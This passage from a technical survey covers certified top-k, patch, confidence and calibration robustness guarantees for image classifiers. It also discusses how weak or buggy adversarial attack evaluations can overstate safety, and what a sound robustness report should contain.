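Two methods can estimate the probabilities. The simpler one counts only the true class's votes and assumes that any rival class could have all the remaining votes. In the example, this reduces the top-1 radius from 0.21 to 0 but the top-3 radius only from 0.35 to 0.34. The other method bounds every class separately and divides the allowed failure probability among them. It gave better results at small radii, while the simpler method was better at large radii, where the true class has nearly all the votes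 anyway.

### Certified top-k accuracy

Certified top-k accuracy at radius r is the share of test images whose true class has a certified top-k radius of at least r. Jia, Cao and colleagues measured it on ResNets, using 100,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.1%. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, they obtained:

| Dataset | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |
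| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |

A classifier that always returned the same three classes, whatever the image, would have a certified top-3 accuracy of 30% at any radius on a balanced ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10. Rescaling for chance shrinks the gain from top-1 to top-3 on CIFAR-10 from 22 points to 14. On ImageNet, chance is only 0.3% for the top 3, so the correction hardly matters.

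Adding less noise makes the smoothed classifier more accurate on clean images, but its certified accuracy falls faster as the radius grows.

### Counting changed pixels

Some attackers change a few pixels completely instead of changing every pixel slightly. The natural budget is then the number of changed pixels, known as the ℓ0 norm. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, certify top-k predictions for this budget by replacing the Gaussian noise with randomized ablation. Each copy keeps e randomly chosen pixels and sets the rest to a fixed value. If the image has d pixels and the attacker changes r of them, the share of copies that contain at least one changed pixel is

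$$\Delta_r = 1 - \binom{d-r}{e}\Big/\binom{d}{e}$$

The true class is certain to stay in the top k if

$$p - \Delta_r > \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{q_t + \Delta_r}{t}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each copy keeps 50 of them, so changing five pixels affects 22% of the copies. If the stop-sign vote shares above came from such an image, stop sign would be certain to stay first if any three pixels were changed, and in the top 3 if any six were. The number of changed pixels covered by the proof is the best possible for k = 1 and at most one too low for larger k.

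| Dataset | Top-1, 1 pixel | Top-3, 1 pixel | Top-1, 5 pixels | Top-3, 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.6% | 88.6% | 63.6% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 74.0% | 60.8% | 69.2% |

The decline is smaller on ImageNet, probably because each copy keeps a smaller share of the image. When a copy keeps 1,000 of the 224 × 224 pixels, changing five pixels affects only about 10% of the copies. The experiments used 500 test images per dataset, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

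Converting the Gaussian-noise certificates into pixel counts gives much weaker results. For five pixels, certified top-3 accuracy is 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 9.0% on ImageNet. Completely changing five colour pixels can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √15 (about 3.9), far beyond the radius of most Gaussian certificates.

### Patches

A patch attacker can change everything within one region of the image, for example by putting a sticker on a product. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* presents CostCert, a top-k certificate for this threat. CostCert also counts votes, but each copy contains only one narrow strip of the image. A patch can affect only the strips it overlaps, so the attacker controls a limited number of votes.

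In the paper's example, 17 strips cast 9 votes for panda, 4 for cat and 4 for dog. The patch covers three strips that voted for panda, which leaves 6, 4 and 4 votes outside the attacker's control. The attacker needs four votes to raise both cat and dog to 6 and push panda out of the top 2, but controls only three, so panda stays in the top 2. CostCert repeats this check for every possible patch position.

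Earlier methods compared panda with each rival separately. They would count the attacker's three votes twice, once for cat and once for dog, and so would guarantee only that panda places third out of three. The theorem of Jia, Cao and colleagues avoids this double counting by summing the rivals' probabilities.

The experiments used ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. All images were 224 by 224 pixels, and the patches were square. The experiments mainly compared CostCert with PatchGuard, an earlier method that the CostCert team reimplemented on the same type of network.

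| Dataset | Patch area | CostCert, top-1 | PatchGuard, top-1 | CostCert, top-5 | PatchGuard, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 66.4% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| GTSRB | 0.4% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| GTSRB | 2.4% | 30.1% | 31.5% | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 53.7% | 54.5% | 75.9% | 74.0% |
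| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 40.7% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 63.9% |

PatchGuard is slightly better for the top 1, but CostCert is better for the top 5, and its lead grows as the patch gets larger. With a patch 96 pixels wide, which covers about 18% of the image, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images for the top 5 or top 10, depending on the dataset, while PatchGuard certified none.

On 2,365 ImageNet images, all 224 strips voted for the true class. A 96-pixel patch overlaps up to 114 strips, which leaves the true class with 110 votes that the patch cannot change. One rival could overtake it with 114 votes, but two rivals would need 220 between them, so the true class is certain to stay in the top 2. PatchGuard could guarantee only a place in the top 1,000, which is every class in the dataset.

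### When the whole top-k set must stay the same

All the certificates so far concern only the true class. That suits a benchmark, where the evaluator has the labels, but an operator doesn't know the true class of a new image. One could instead require the set of top k classes to stay the same. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, show that this requirement isn't weaker than ordinary robustness, even though top-5 accuracy is weaker than top-1 accuracy. A prediction can be robust at k = 1 but not at k = 5, because a perturbation that leaves the first class in place can still swap the fifth and sixth, which changes the top-5 set.

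Their relaxed top-K robustness requires only that some set of the leading k classes, with k no larger than K, stays the same. If $F^k(x)$ is the set of the k highest-scored classes, the condition is

$$\exists\, k \le K \;\text{ such that }\; F^k(x') = F^k(x) \;\text{ for all } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Any prediction that is robust at k = 1 meets this condition for every K. Leino and Fredrikson's formula reverses the two quantifiers, which would allow a different k for each perturbation, but their explanation and certification method both use a single k, as this condition does.

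Suppose an attacker can close any gap of less than 1 between two logits, but no larger gap. The table applies the three conditions to the clean stop-sign photograph and to a harder photograph with the same clean probabilities as output A.

| Photograph | Condition | k or K = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True class stays in the top k | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Original | Whole top-k set stays the same | yes | no | no | no |
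| Original | Relaxed top-K robustness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Harder | True class stays in the top k | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Harder | Whole top-k set stays the same | no | yes | no | no |
| Harder | Relaxed top-K robustness | no | yes | yes | yes |

The true-class and relaxed conditions agree here but can differ. If the logits of five classes were spaced 0.9 apart and the true class ranked first, it could fall to second place but no further. Any two neighbours could still swap, so no top-k set would be stable for k from 1 to 4. Conversely, a model that always classified a stop sign as a billboard could meet the relaxed condition even though the label is wrong.

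Leino and Fredrikson certify their condition without random noise. They compute a limit on how fast the gap between two logits can change as the image changes, and check whether some leading set is far enough ahead of the other classes. If no set is, the network rejects the image. An image counts as a success if the largest stable set contains the correct label. At a budget of 0.141, the results were:

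| Dataset | K | Success, ordinary | Success, relaxed | Rejected, ordinary | Rejected, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 3 | 74.9% | 90.8% | 20.4% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 28.1% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5 | 22.4% | 27.7% | 63.9% | 44.7% |

Part of the improvement comes from the easier criterion, but training for the relaxed condition may also help. On CIFAR-100, the network trained this way gave a top-1 guarantee for 5% of the images that the ordinary network rejected.

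Each EuroSAT satellite image has one land-use label, although an image labelled "highway" may also show fields or houses. The ordinary network rejected 39% of the highway images. The relaxed network certified 72% of those rejected images, often with sets such as "highway" and "annual crop", a reasonable answer for a picture of a road through a field.

A stable set can also contain unrelated classes. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define affinity robustness, which requires the set to fall within a group of classes chosen in advance. With CIFAR-100's 20 groups of related classes, the success rate was 32.3%, between the ordinary and relaxed results.

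In document ranking, "certified top-K robustness" has another meaning. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for a guarantee that no document ranked below K can enter the top K through changes to its words.

### Certified confidence

Ordinary smoothing discards the network's confidence. A two-class network might choose the same class on 95% of the noisy copies but give it a probability of only 0.51 each time. Its certified radius would be the same as if each probability were 0.99. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) keep this information by averaging the class probabilities over the noisy copies, and they prove a limit on how far the average can fall.

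Their simpler bound uses only the average. If a class has an average confidence of c, then after any perturbation of ℓ2 size R its average confidence is at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(c) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The stronger bound uses the distribution of the confidences. Choose levels $s_1 < \dots < s_n$, with $s_0 = 0$, and let $p_j$ be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy has a confidence of at least $s_j$. The average confidence after the perturbation is then at least

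$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Suppose the average confidence in stop sign is 0.80, σ is 0.5 and R is 0.25. The simpler bound guarantees an average confidence of at least 0.63, a drop of at most 0.17. If the confidence is 0.90 on half the noisy copies and 0.70 on the other half, the stronger bound is 0.7 + 0.2 × Φ(−0.5) = 0.76, a drop of at most 0.04. The simpler bound is weaker because it must also hold when the network gives stop sign a probability of 1 on some copies and 0 on others, which would make the average much easier to change.

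These figures do not include sampling error. Kumar and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every noisy copy has a confidence of 0.55. With perfect knowledge of the distribution, the certified radius would be infinite, but with 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.1%, their sampling bound guarantees a confidence above 0.5 only up to about 1.2σ. The simpler bound would give at most 0.13σ. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found significantly larger radii with the stronger bound.

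They certify the expected margin in the same way. This margin is a lower bound on the gap between the average confidences of the two leading classes.

### Certified calibration

A guarantee for each image's confidence doesn't directly limit the calibration error over a whole dataset. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) show why this matters in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, using attacks that leave every predicted label unchanged. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, one attack raised the calibration error of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 from 3.7% to 47.2%. Adversarial training reduced the damage, but the worst attack at that budget still raised the error from 9.0% to 13.5%.

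Their certificates start from two guarantees for each image: the label can't change, and its confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The worst possible Brier score for the top label is easy to find. The attacker lowers every correct prediction's confidence to l and raises every wrong one's to u, which gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[c_i\,(1-l_i)^2 + (1-c_i)\,u_i^2\Big]$$

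where $c_i$ is 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the attacker can move each confidence in the ten-photograph example by at most 0.10. The worst Brier score is then 0.12, compared with 0.07 before the attack.

Calibration error is harder to bound, because the confidence errors of correct and wrong predictions in the same bin can partly cancel out. With two bins split at 0.70, the changes that maximise the Brier score raise the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.22. They lower the least confident correct prediction from 0.72 to 0.62, which moves it into the lower bin with the two wrong ones. If the attacker lowers it only to 0.70, it stays in the upper bin, and the calibration error is 0.29.

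Emde and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program to search over the bin assignments and the confidences together. They call the result an approximate certificate. Unlike the Brier bound, it isn't strictly a guarantee, because the search may miss the worst case.

The limits on confidence also restrict how much the attacker can reorder the predictions. In the ten-photograph example, the attacker can reverse the order of only one of the 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction, the pair with confidences 0.72 and 0.55. AUROC therefore can't fall below 15/16, or about 0.94, whereas the unrestricted reversal reduced it to 0.

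*CalCErt* (2026) applies certified calibration to medical image classifiers. It gives a separate bound for each confidence bin and requires no retraining. It reports usable, non-vacuous bounds across 11 classification tasks, five kinds of perturbation and four network architectures. Calling a bound non-vacuous is a modest claim, because it means only that the bound is below the largest possible error.

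### Limits of the guarantees

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so it does not protect an operator who runs the base network alone. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, also describes the certificate as applying to the smoothed classifier. Running the smoothed classifier takes a lot of compute because each prediction requires many passes through the network. The classifier can also abstain when the votes are too close to settle the order.

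The guarantee also covers only one norm and radius. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 limits the overall size of a perturbation, while the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits the change to each value. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally reaches that radius when each change is only 2.3/255. For a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, the figure is 0.33/255, about a twelfth of the usual budget of 4/255. The certified accuracies of Jia, Cao and colleagues therefore can't be compared directly with RobustBench scores.

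Certificates based on random sampling can be wrong. A failure probability of 0.1% applies to each image separately, so the expected number of false certificates in an evaluation of 10,000 images could be as high as ten. CostCert avoids this risk by checking every strip instead of a random sample, but its proof covers only a single patch of the assumed size and shape.

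## Whether retained rank or confidence shows that a system is safe

Suppose tests of a road-sign classifier find that, under attack, the true class stays in the top 5 on 98% of images and loses only 0.05 of its probability on average. It is tempting to conclude that a system built on this classifier is safe from attackers. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The measured values are close to the worst that an attacker could achieve.
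2. The system uses the ranking or the probabilities, and not only the top label.
3. Mistaking the true class for one ranked near it does little harm.
4. The perturbation budget in the tests resembles what a real attacker can do.
5. A good average means that disastrous cases are rare.

Any of these can be false even if the reported numbers are accurate. A bad score is easier to interpret, because if an attack finds a perturbation within the budget that pushes the true class out of the top 5, further testing cannot change that.

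### How close the measurement is to the worst case

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing can't show this. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searches for one directly. An evaluator therefore needs an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) demonstrates this on thirteen published defences. The researchers read each defence's paper for reasons it might fail, then built an attack around them.

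Standard attacks often fail because of gradient masking, where the gradient at an image doesn't point towards nearby adversarial examples. These examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient misses them. For instance, if the softmax gives the true class a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient gives the attack no direction. Random changes to the input and steps such as rounding can also make gradients useless.

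Carlini and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing: a gradient-free attack beats a white-box gradient attack, a single step beats many steps, a larger budget reduces the success rate, or an attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed on every image.

Retention can be checked the same way. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey. A deterministic classifier then gives every image the same class ranking, so on a balanced dataset with C classes, its worst-case retention at k can't exceed the chance level of k/C. If an attack with that budget leaves retention at 5 on ImageNet well above 0.5%, the attack isn't working properly.

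A recent case shows how large the error can be. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defence that feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. The defence combines predictions from several of the network's layers using an operation called CrossMax, which rescales the layers' scores and then uses the third-highest score for each class, so one or two misled layers can't decide the result.

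The defence did well under AutoAttack. When an attacker optimised a blank image towards "cat", the result had cat-like features, as it does with many truly robust models. But when the evaluators plotted the loss around an image, they found a surface full of spikes. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time.

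They then built a stronger attack in stages, which gave the following robust accuracies at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
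| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so they are uncertain by several points, but the drop from 61.8% to 10.9% is far larger than that. The evaluators used only known techniques. They didn't measure ranks, but retention at 5 is never lower than robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it would therefore be at least 61.8% under AutoAttack but could be as low as 10.9% under the adaptive attack.

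Attacks can contain mistakes too. An earlier version of this evaluation ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, which allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the error. The evaluators now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program.

### DEEPSEC and AttackBench

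Even a large set of measures can mislead when the attacks behind them are weak, as happened with DEEPSEC, a testing platform that helped to popularise ACTC, ACAC and NTE. According to Carlini, DEEPSEC created adversarial images on undefended models and replayed them on the defended ones. This tests only whether the attacks transfer, but the DEEPSEC paper presented the results as white-box robustness.

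Carlini also found faulty implementations in DEEPSEC. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the FGSM attack at a perturbation budget of 0.3, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC's PGD attack succeeded on 82.4% of images, compared with 100% in earlier work. Its version of PGD adversarial training used the wrong loss, too small a network and 20 rounds of training instead of 83. This may be why DEEPSEC ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above it.

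DEEPSEC reported no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so many of the platform's comparisons between attacks could be due to chance. Ranks or confidence drops computed from DEEPSEC's images would have had all of the same problems.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attack implementations differ. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. It scored each attack against the smallest successful perturbations that any attack had found for each image, which together form an empirical best attack.

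The score compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, and $U_a$ and $U_*$ the areas for attack a and for the best attack. Then

$$\text{optimality}(a) = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - U_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - U_*}$$

An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial examples within the budget scores 0. If clean accuracy is 0.9, ε₀ = 1, and the areas are 0.45 for the attack and 0.30 for the best result, the score is (0.9 − 0.45)/(0.9 − 0.30) = 0.75. The published scores are averages over models.

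APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% for ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 with its creators' code and 26% with the ART library's version. ART restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the allowed computation before the attack had tried smaller perturbation budgets. ART's version might do better with more computation. On ImageNet, another library's APGD scored 97% for ℓ∞ attacks and the original scored 39.1%. Cinà, Rony and colleagues attribute this gap to the loss function. The original used cross-entropy, while the other library used a loss based on differences between logits.

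No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns against using ready-made attacks without checking them, especially to test safety-critical systems or satisfy regulators.

AttackBench rewards attacks that change the top label with small perturbations, so a high score doesn't make an attack suitable for measuring rank or confidence. In the ResNet-50 experiments, attacks with three different losses all had a 100% success rate but gave mean ranks from 391 to 1,000. Certified bounds don't depend on the choice of attack, but as Carlini and colleagues note, they cover only the images that the evaluator certified.

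### What the system does with the output

A car that acts only on the top label would respond to output A as if the sign were a yield sign. The stop sign label ranks second, with a probability of 0.42, but this doesn't affect what the car does. If an attack always moved the stop sign label to second place, retention at 2 and at 5 would both be 100%, and the car would misread every stop sign.

When an analyst chooses from a shortlist of the model's five highest-ranked labels, top-1 accuracy may matter little. Retention at 5 is then the share of attacked images for which the correct label is on the list, but the analyst's accuracy also depends on how often they pick it. If the correct label is listed for 90% of attacked images and the analyst picks it 80% of the time when it is listed, the analyst gets 72% right. The analyst may also do worse under attack than on ordinary images, because the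 attacker can fill the other places with plausible alternatives. Ordered top-K attacks already let an attacker choose and arrange the leading labels.

Probabilities matter if the system has a rule that uses them. Suppose a car stops whenever the probability of "stop sign" is above 0.10. It would stop for outputs A and C but not for B, so the true class's probability under attack would be a useful safety measure. An attacker who knew the rule would try to push that probability below 0.10, and the evaluator should use an attack with the same aim. A system that sends uncertain cases to a person relies on errors having lower confidence than correct answers, and ACE can reverse that order without changing a label.

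Brama and colleagues give weapon screening as a case where top-1 accuracy is too strict. If a scanner sounds an alarm for any weapon, mistaking a shotgun for a rifle matters little. But retention is also a poor measure of whether the alarm would sound. "Shotgun" has the same rank whether it comes second to "rifle", which triggers the alarm, or to "dog", which doesn't.

An evaluator could instead measure how often the top label is any weapon. The scanner could also add up the probabilities of all the weapon classes. If an attacked image gave "dog" 0.40 and "shotgun", "rifle" and "pistol" 0.20 each, the top label would be wrong, but the combined probability of a weapon would be 0.60. For a scanner that uses this sum, the right measure is the lowest combined probability an attacker can reach.

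### The harm of a nearby mistake

In output A, the true class falls only one place, but the result could be a crash. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign may slow down without stopping, and so may enter a junction before it can detect crossing traffic. The table gives illustrative costs for each wrong label:

| Wrong label for a stop sign | Rank on the clean photograph | Cost |
|---|---|---|
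| Yield | 2 | 6 |
| Speed limit | 3 | 10 |
| No entry | 4 | 1 |
| Billboard | 5 | 10 |

NLOR, the new label's rank on the clean image, would be worse for a change to "no entry" than for a change to "yield". But the change to "no entry" is the least harmful mistake in this table, because the car would stop or turn away. An absurd label can also rank high on a clean image. The model ranked "seat belt" fifth on Brama and colleagues' clean toy poodle photograph, so an attack that changed the label to "seat belt" would have produced one of the model's original top five labels.

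The harm from a mistake also depends on which class is mistaken for which. A car that mistakes a yield sign for a stop sign only stops unnecessarily, which is less dangerous than the reverse. Wu-Palmer similarity and the cosine between class templates are the same in both directions, so neither captures this difference.

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, therefore put the costs in a matrix, where $C_{yj}$ is the cost of labelling an image of class y as class j. They give the example of malware, where classifying a malicious program as harmless is worse than the reverse. If S is the set of test images for which at least one mistake has a cost, then

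$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\sum_{j} C_{yj}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\text{no proof rules out label } j \text{ for } x\big]$$

For one stop-sign image, the proof rules out "speed limit" and "billboard" but not "yield" or "no entry", so the robust cost is 6 + 1 = 7. An attacker can cause only one of these mistakes at a time, so the worst possible cost is 6. The sum is useful for comparing models, but the maximum is a better estimate of the harm from a single attack.

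Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, use the costs to adapt the smoothing certificate. They replace the runner-up's vote probability in the radius formula with that of the most probable costly class:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{j:\,C_{yj}>0} p_j\big)\Big)$$

Cost-sensitive certification gives no larger guarantee than the top-1 radius when the runner-up class is a dangerous mistake. In the earlier smoothing example, "stop sign" had 50% of the votes, "yield" 20%, "speed limit" 15% and the other two classes less, and the top-1 radius was 0.21. If only "speed limit" and "billboard" are dangerous, no perturbation smaller than 0.26 can produce a dangerous label. If "yield" is also dangerous, the radius is still 0.21.

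*Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) notes that the costs in a cost matrix can be hard to quantify. An attacker who knows the matrix can aim for the mistake with the highest cost, so the threat model should specify whether the attacker knows it. Rough costs may still be better than none, because a report that counts only ranks treats all mistakes at the same rank as equally harmful.

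Some researchers use a hierarchy of classes instead. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) describes an approach that counts an adversarial example only if the new label falls outside the true label's broader category. This works for dog breeds if every breed calls for the same response. If the hierarchy put all traffic signs in one category, the approach would ignore a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign.

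### The tested budget and the real attacker

Carlini and colleagues describe ℓp-norm budgets as highly limited and an imperfect match for real threats, but useful because they make robustness precise enough to measure. They expect a model that fails under such a budget to fail under more realistic attacks too. But a model that withstands attacks within the budget may still fail under others, so high retention at 8/255 is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who isn't bound by that limit.

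Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change the covered pixels by up to 255 steps, instead of the 8 allowed in the ℓ∞ model, but can't change the rest of the image. The sticker must also work from different distances and angles. This attacker is much stronger than the ℓ∞ attacker in one respect and weaker in others, so the ℓ∞ score could overestimate or underestimate robustness to stickers. In malware detection, the change may not need to be small, because the altered program only has to keep working and avoid detection.

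A budget can also be too large. DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual size, and budgets as high as 0.6 in other tests. With budgets that large, the attacker can erase the object, so the image no longer has a clear true class. On MNIST, DEEPSEC's attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. That can't be a property of the model, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

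The result also depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything but the key is public. A system's good score against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is weak evidence that it will withstand one who does.

Considering realistic attackers can also make a threat seem less serious. Carlini and colleagues point out that the literature often uses attacks on self-driving cars' sign recognition as an example, although real attackers may have little financial reason to carry them out. Spammers and malware authors have an obvious financial motive. A safety claim should therefore specify who the attacker is and what they gain, as well as the norm and size of the perturbation.

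### What averages hide

DEEPSEC averaged its results over different attacks and even different norms. According to Carlini, a reported robustness of 60% would then mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (ℓ∞ with 50% probability, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0 with 5%) and then a random attack for that norm. A real attacker would use whatever works best instead of choosing at random.

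Average accuracy across attacks can hide a weakness to one of them. Suppose that defence X keeps 90% of images correct under three attacks and 10% under a fourth, while defence Y keeps 60% correct under all four. X has the higher average, 70% against 60%, but an attacker can choose the fourth attack. Reporting accuracy under the single most effective attack helps but can still be too optimistic. If one attack fools a model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack but zero against an attacker who can use both.

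Averages over images can also hide a few severe failures. Suppose an attack lowers the true class's probability by 0.05 on each of 100 images in one model. In another model, it lowers that probability by 0.01 on 95 images and by 0.81 on the other five. The mean drop is 0.05 in both models. The median drop is 0.05 in the first and 0.01 in the second, which makes the second look better despite its five severe failures. Those failures are visible only in the upper tail of the drops.

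A measure of how serious a model's mistakes are can improve because the model makes more mistakes. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes on 100 images, five with a severity of 2 and five with a severity of 8, so the mean severity per mistake is 5. A second model makes the same ten mistakes and ten more with a severity of 1. Its mean severity per mistake is only 3, although it makes twice as many mistakes. Dividing the total severity by all 100 images gives 0.50 for the first model and 0.60 for the second, which correctly ranks the second model as worse.

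*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that existing methods lowered the average severity of mistakes largely by adding mild ones. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) compared its method with several others on a version of ImageNet with a class hierarchy. Four of the others had a lower average severity but made many more mistakes at every level of severity. Both papers tested mistakes made without an attack, but adding mild mistakes also lowers the average under attack.

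DEEPSEC's choice of denominator also made the weaker of two attacks look stronger. Both attacks pushed images towards the least likely class, the weaker one in a single step and the stronger one over many steps. DEEPSEC calculated each attack's success rate using only the images that had fooled the undefended model, which left 134 images for the single-step attack and 1,000 for the iterative one. Against PGD adversarial training, the single-step attack fooled the model on 39% of its images, or about 52, and the iterative attack on 16.3%, or about 163.

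A finite test also cannot rule out rare failures. If none of 10,000 attacked images fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. With 100 images, the limit is about 3%. Both limits assume that the test images are representative and that the attack finds every failure.

### The case for graded measures

Rank and confidence measures still have uses. They can distinguish between attacks with equal top-1 success and show partial damage when the predicted label stays the same. If two models have 0% robust accuracy, they can still show whether a change in training has helped.

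Brama and colleagues argue that graded measures help in choosing test attacks because they can reveal when a test set contains only weak ones. If an airport tests its scanner only with attacks that make it mistake one kind of shotgun for another, a defence may look effective and still fail against attacks that make the scanner mistake a shotgun for an animal.

Mopuri and colleagues report that strong attacks such as PGD reach high fooling rates on dog photographs largely by confusing one breed with another. They worry that a high fooling rate reported without that detail could make the models look worse to policymakers than they are.

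There is also evidence that models can become more robust while their mistakes become less severe. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) trained models on plant and animal photographs, gradually introducing the levels of the class hierarchy. This raised robustness by 1.85% and reduced the average severity of mistakes under attack by 0.17. Higher top-1 accuracy does not guarantee less severe mistakes, however. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* cites a 2020 finding that top-1 accuracy on clean images had risen steadily over five years while mistake severity stayed about the same.

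The claims made for these measures are not enough for a safety argument. Mopuri and colleagues acknowledge that a robust system should resist every change of label, even though some changes do less harm in practice. Brama and colleagues exclude the risk from unknown attacks because computing their measures requires full knowledge of the attack or defence.

Retained rank is the strongest evidence of safety for a system like the analyst's shortlist. Retention at 5 is a better safety measure than robust accuracy there if the evaluator attacks the top-5 margin directly, uses a realistic budget, and knows that the analyst reliably recognises the right label. Retention at 5 is almost irrelevant to the safety of the car that acts on the top label.

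### What a sound report contains

Carlini and colleagues provide a long checklist for evaluations but warn against following it mechanically. An ineffective defence could pass every item, and PGD adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not meet them all. With that caution, a report on rank and confidence should include:

1. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy first, under adaptive attacks and a stated threat model. For each image, count the worst result over all attacks, and plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget.
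2. Retention at several values of k, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, with the chance level for the dataset.
3. The attack loss used for each measure, with the number and size of the steps, the stopping rule and the software. Doubling the number of steps should not change the result noticeably.
4. The denominator, and whether the evaluator tracked the true class or the pre-attack label.
5. The median and the tail of the ranks and confidence drops, such as the value that the worst 5% of images exceed, along with the variation between repeated runs.
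6. Calibration under attack, including attacks that change confidence and leave labels alone. Confidence drops need a common temperature calibration before anyone compares models, and a system that rejects uncertain inputs also needs its error rate at each level of coverage.
7. A cost for each type of error, with the full cost matrix and the highest cost that the attacks reached on each image.
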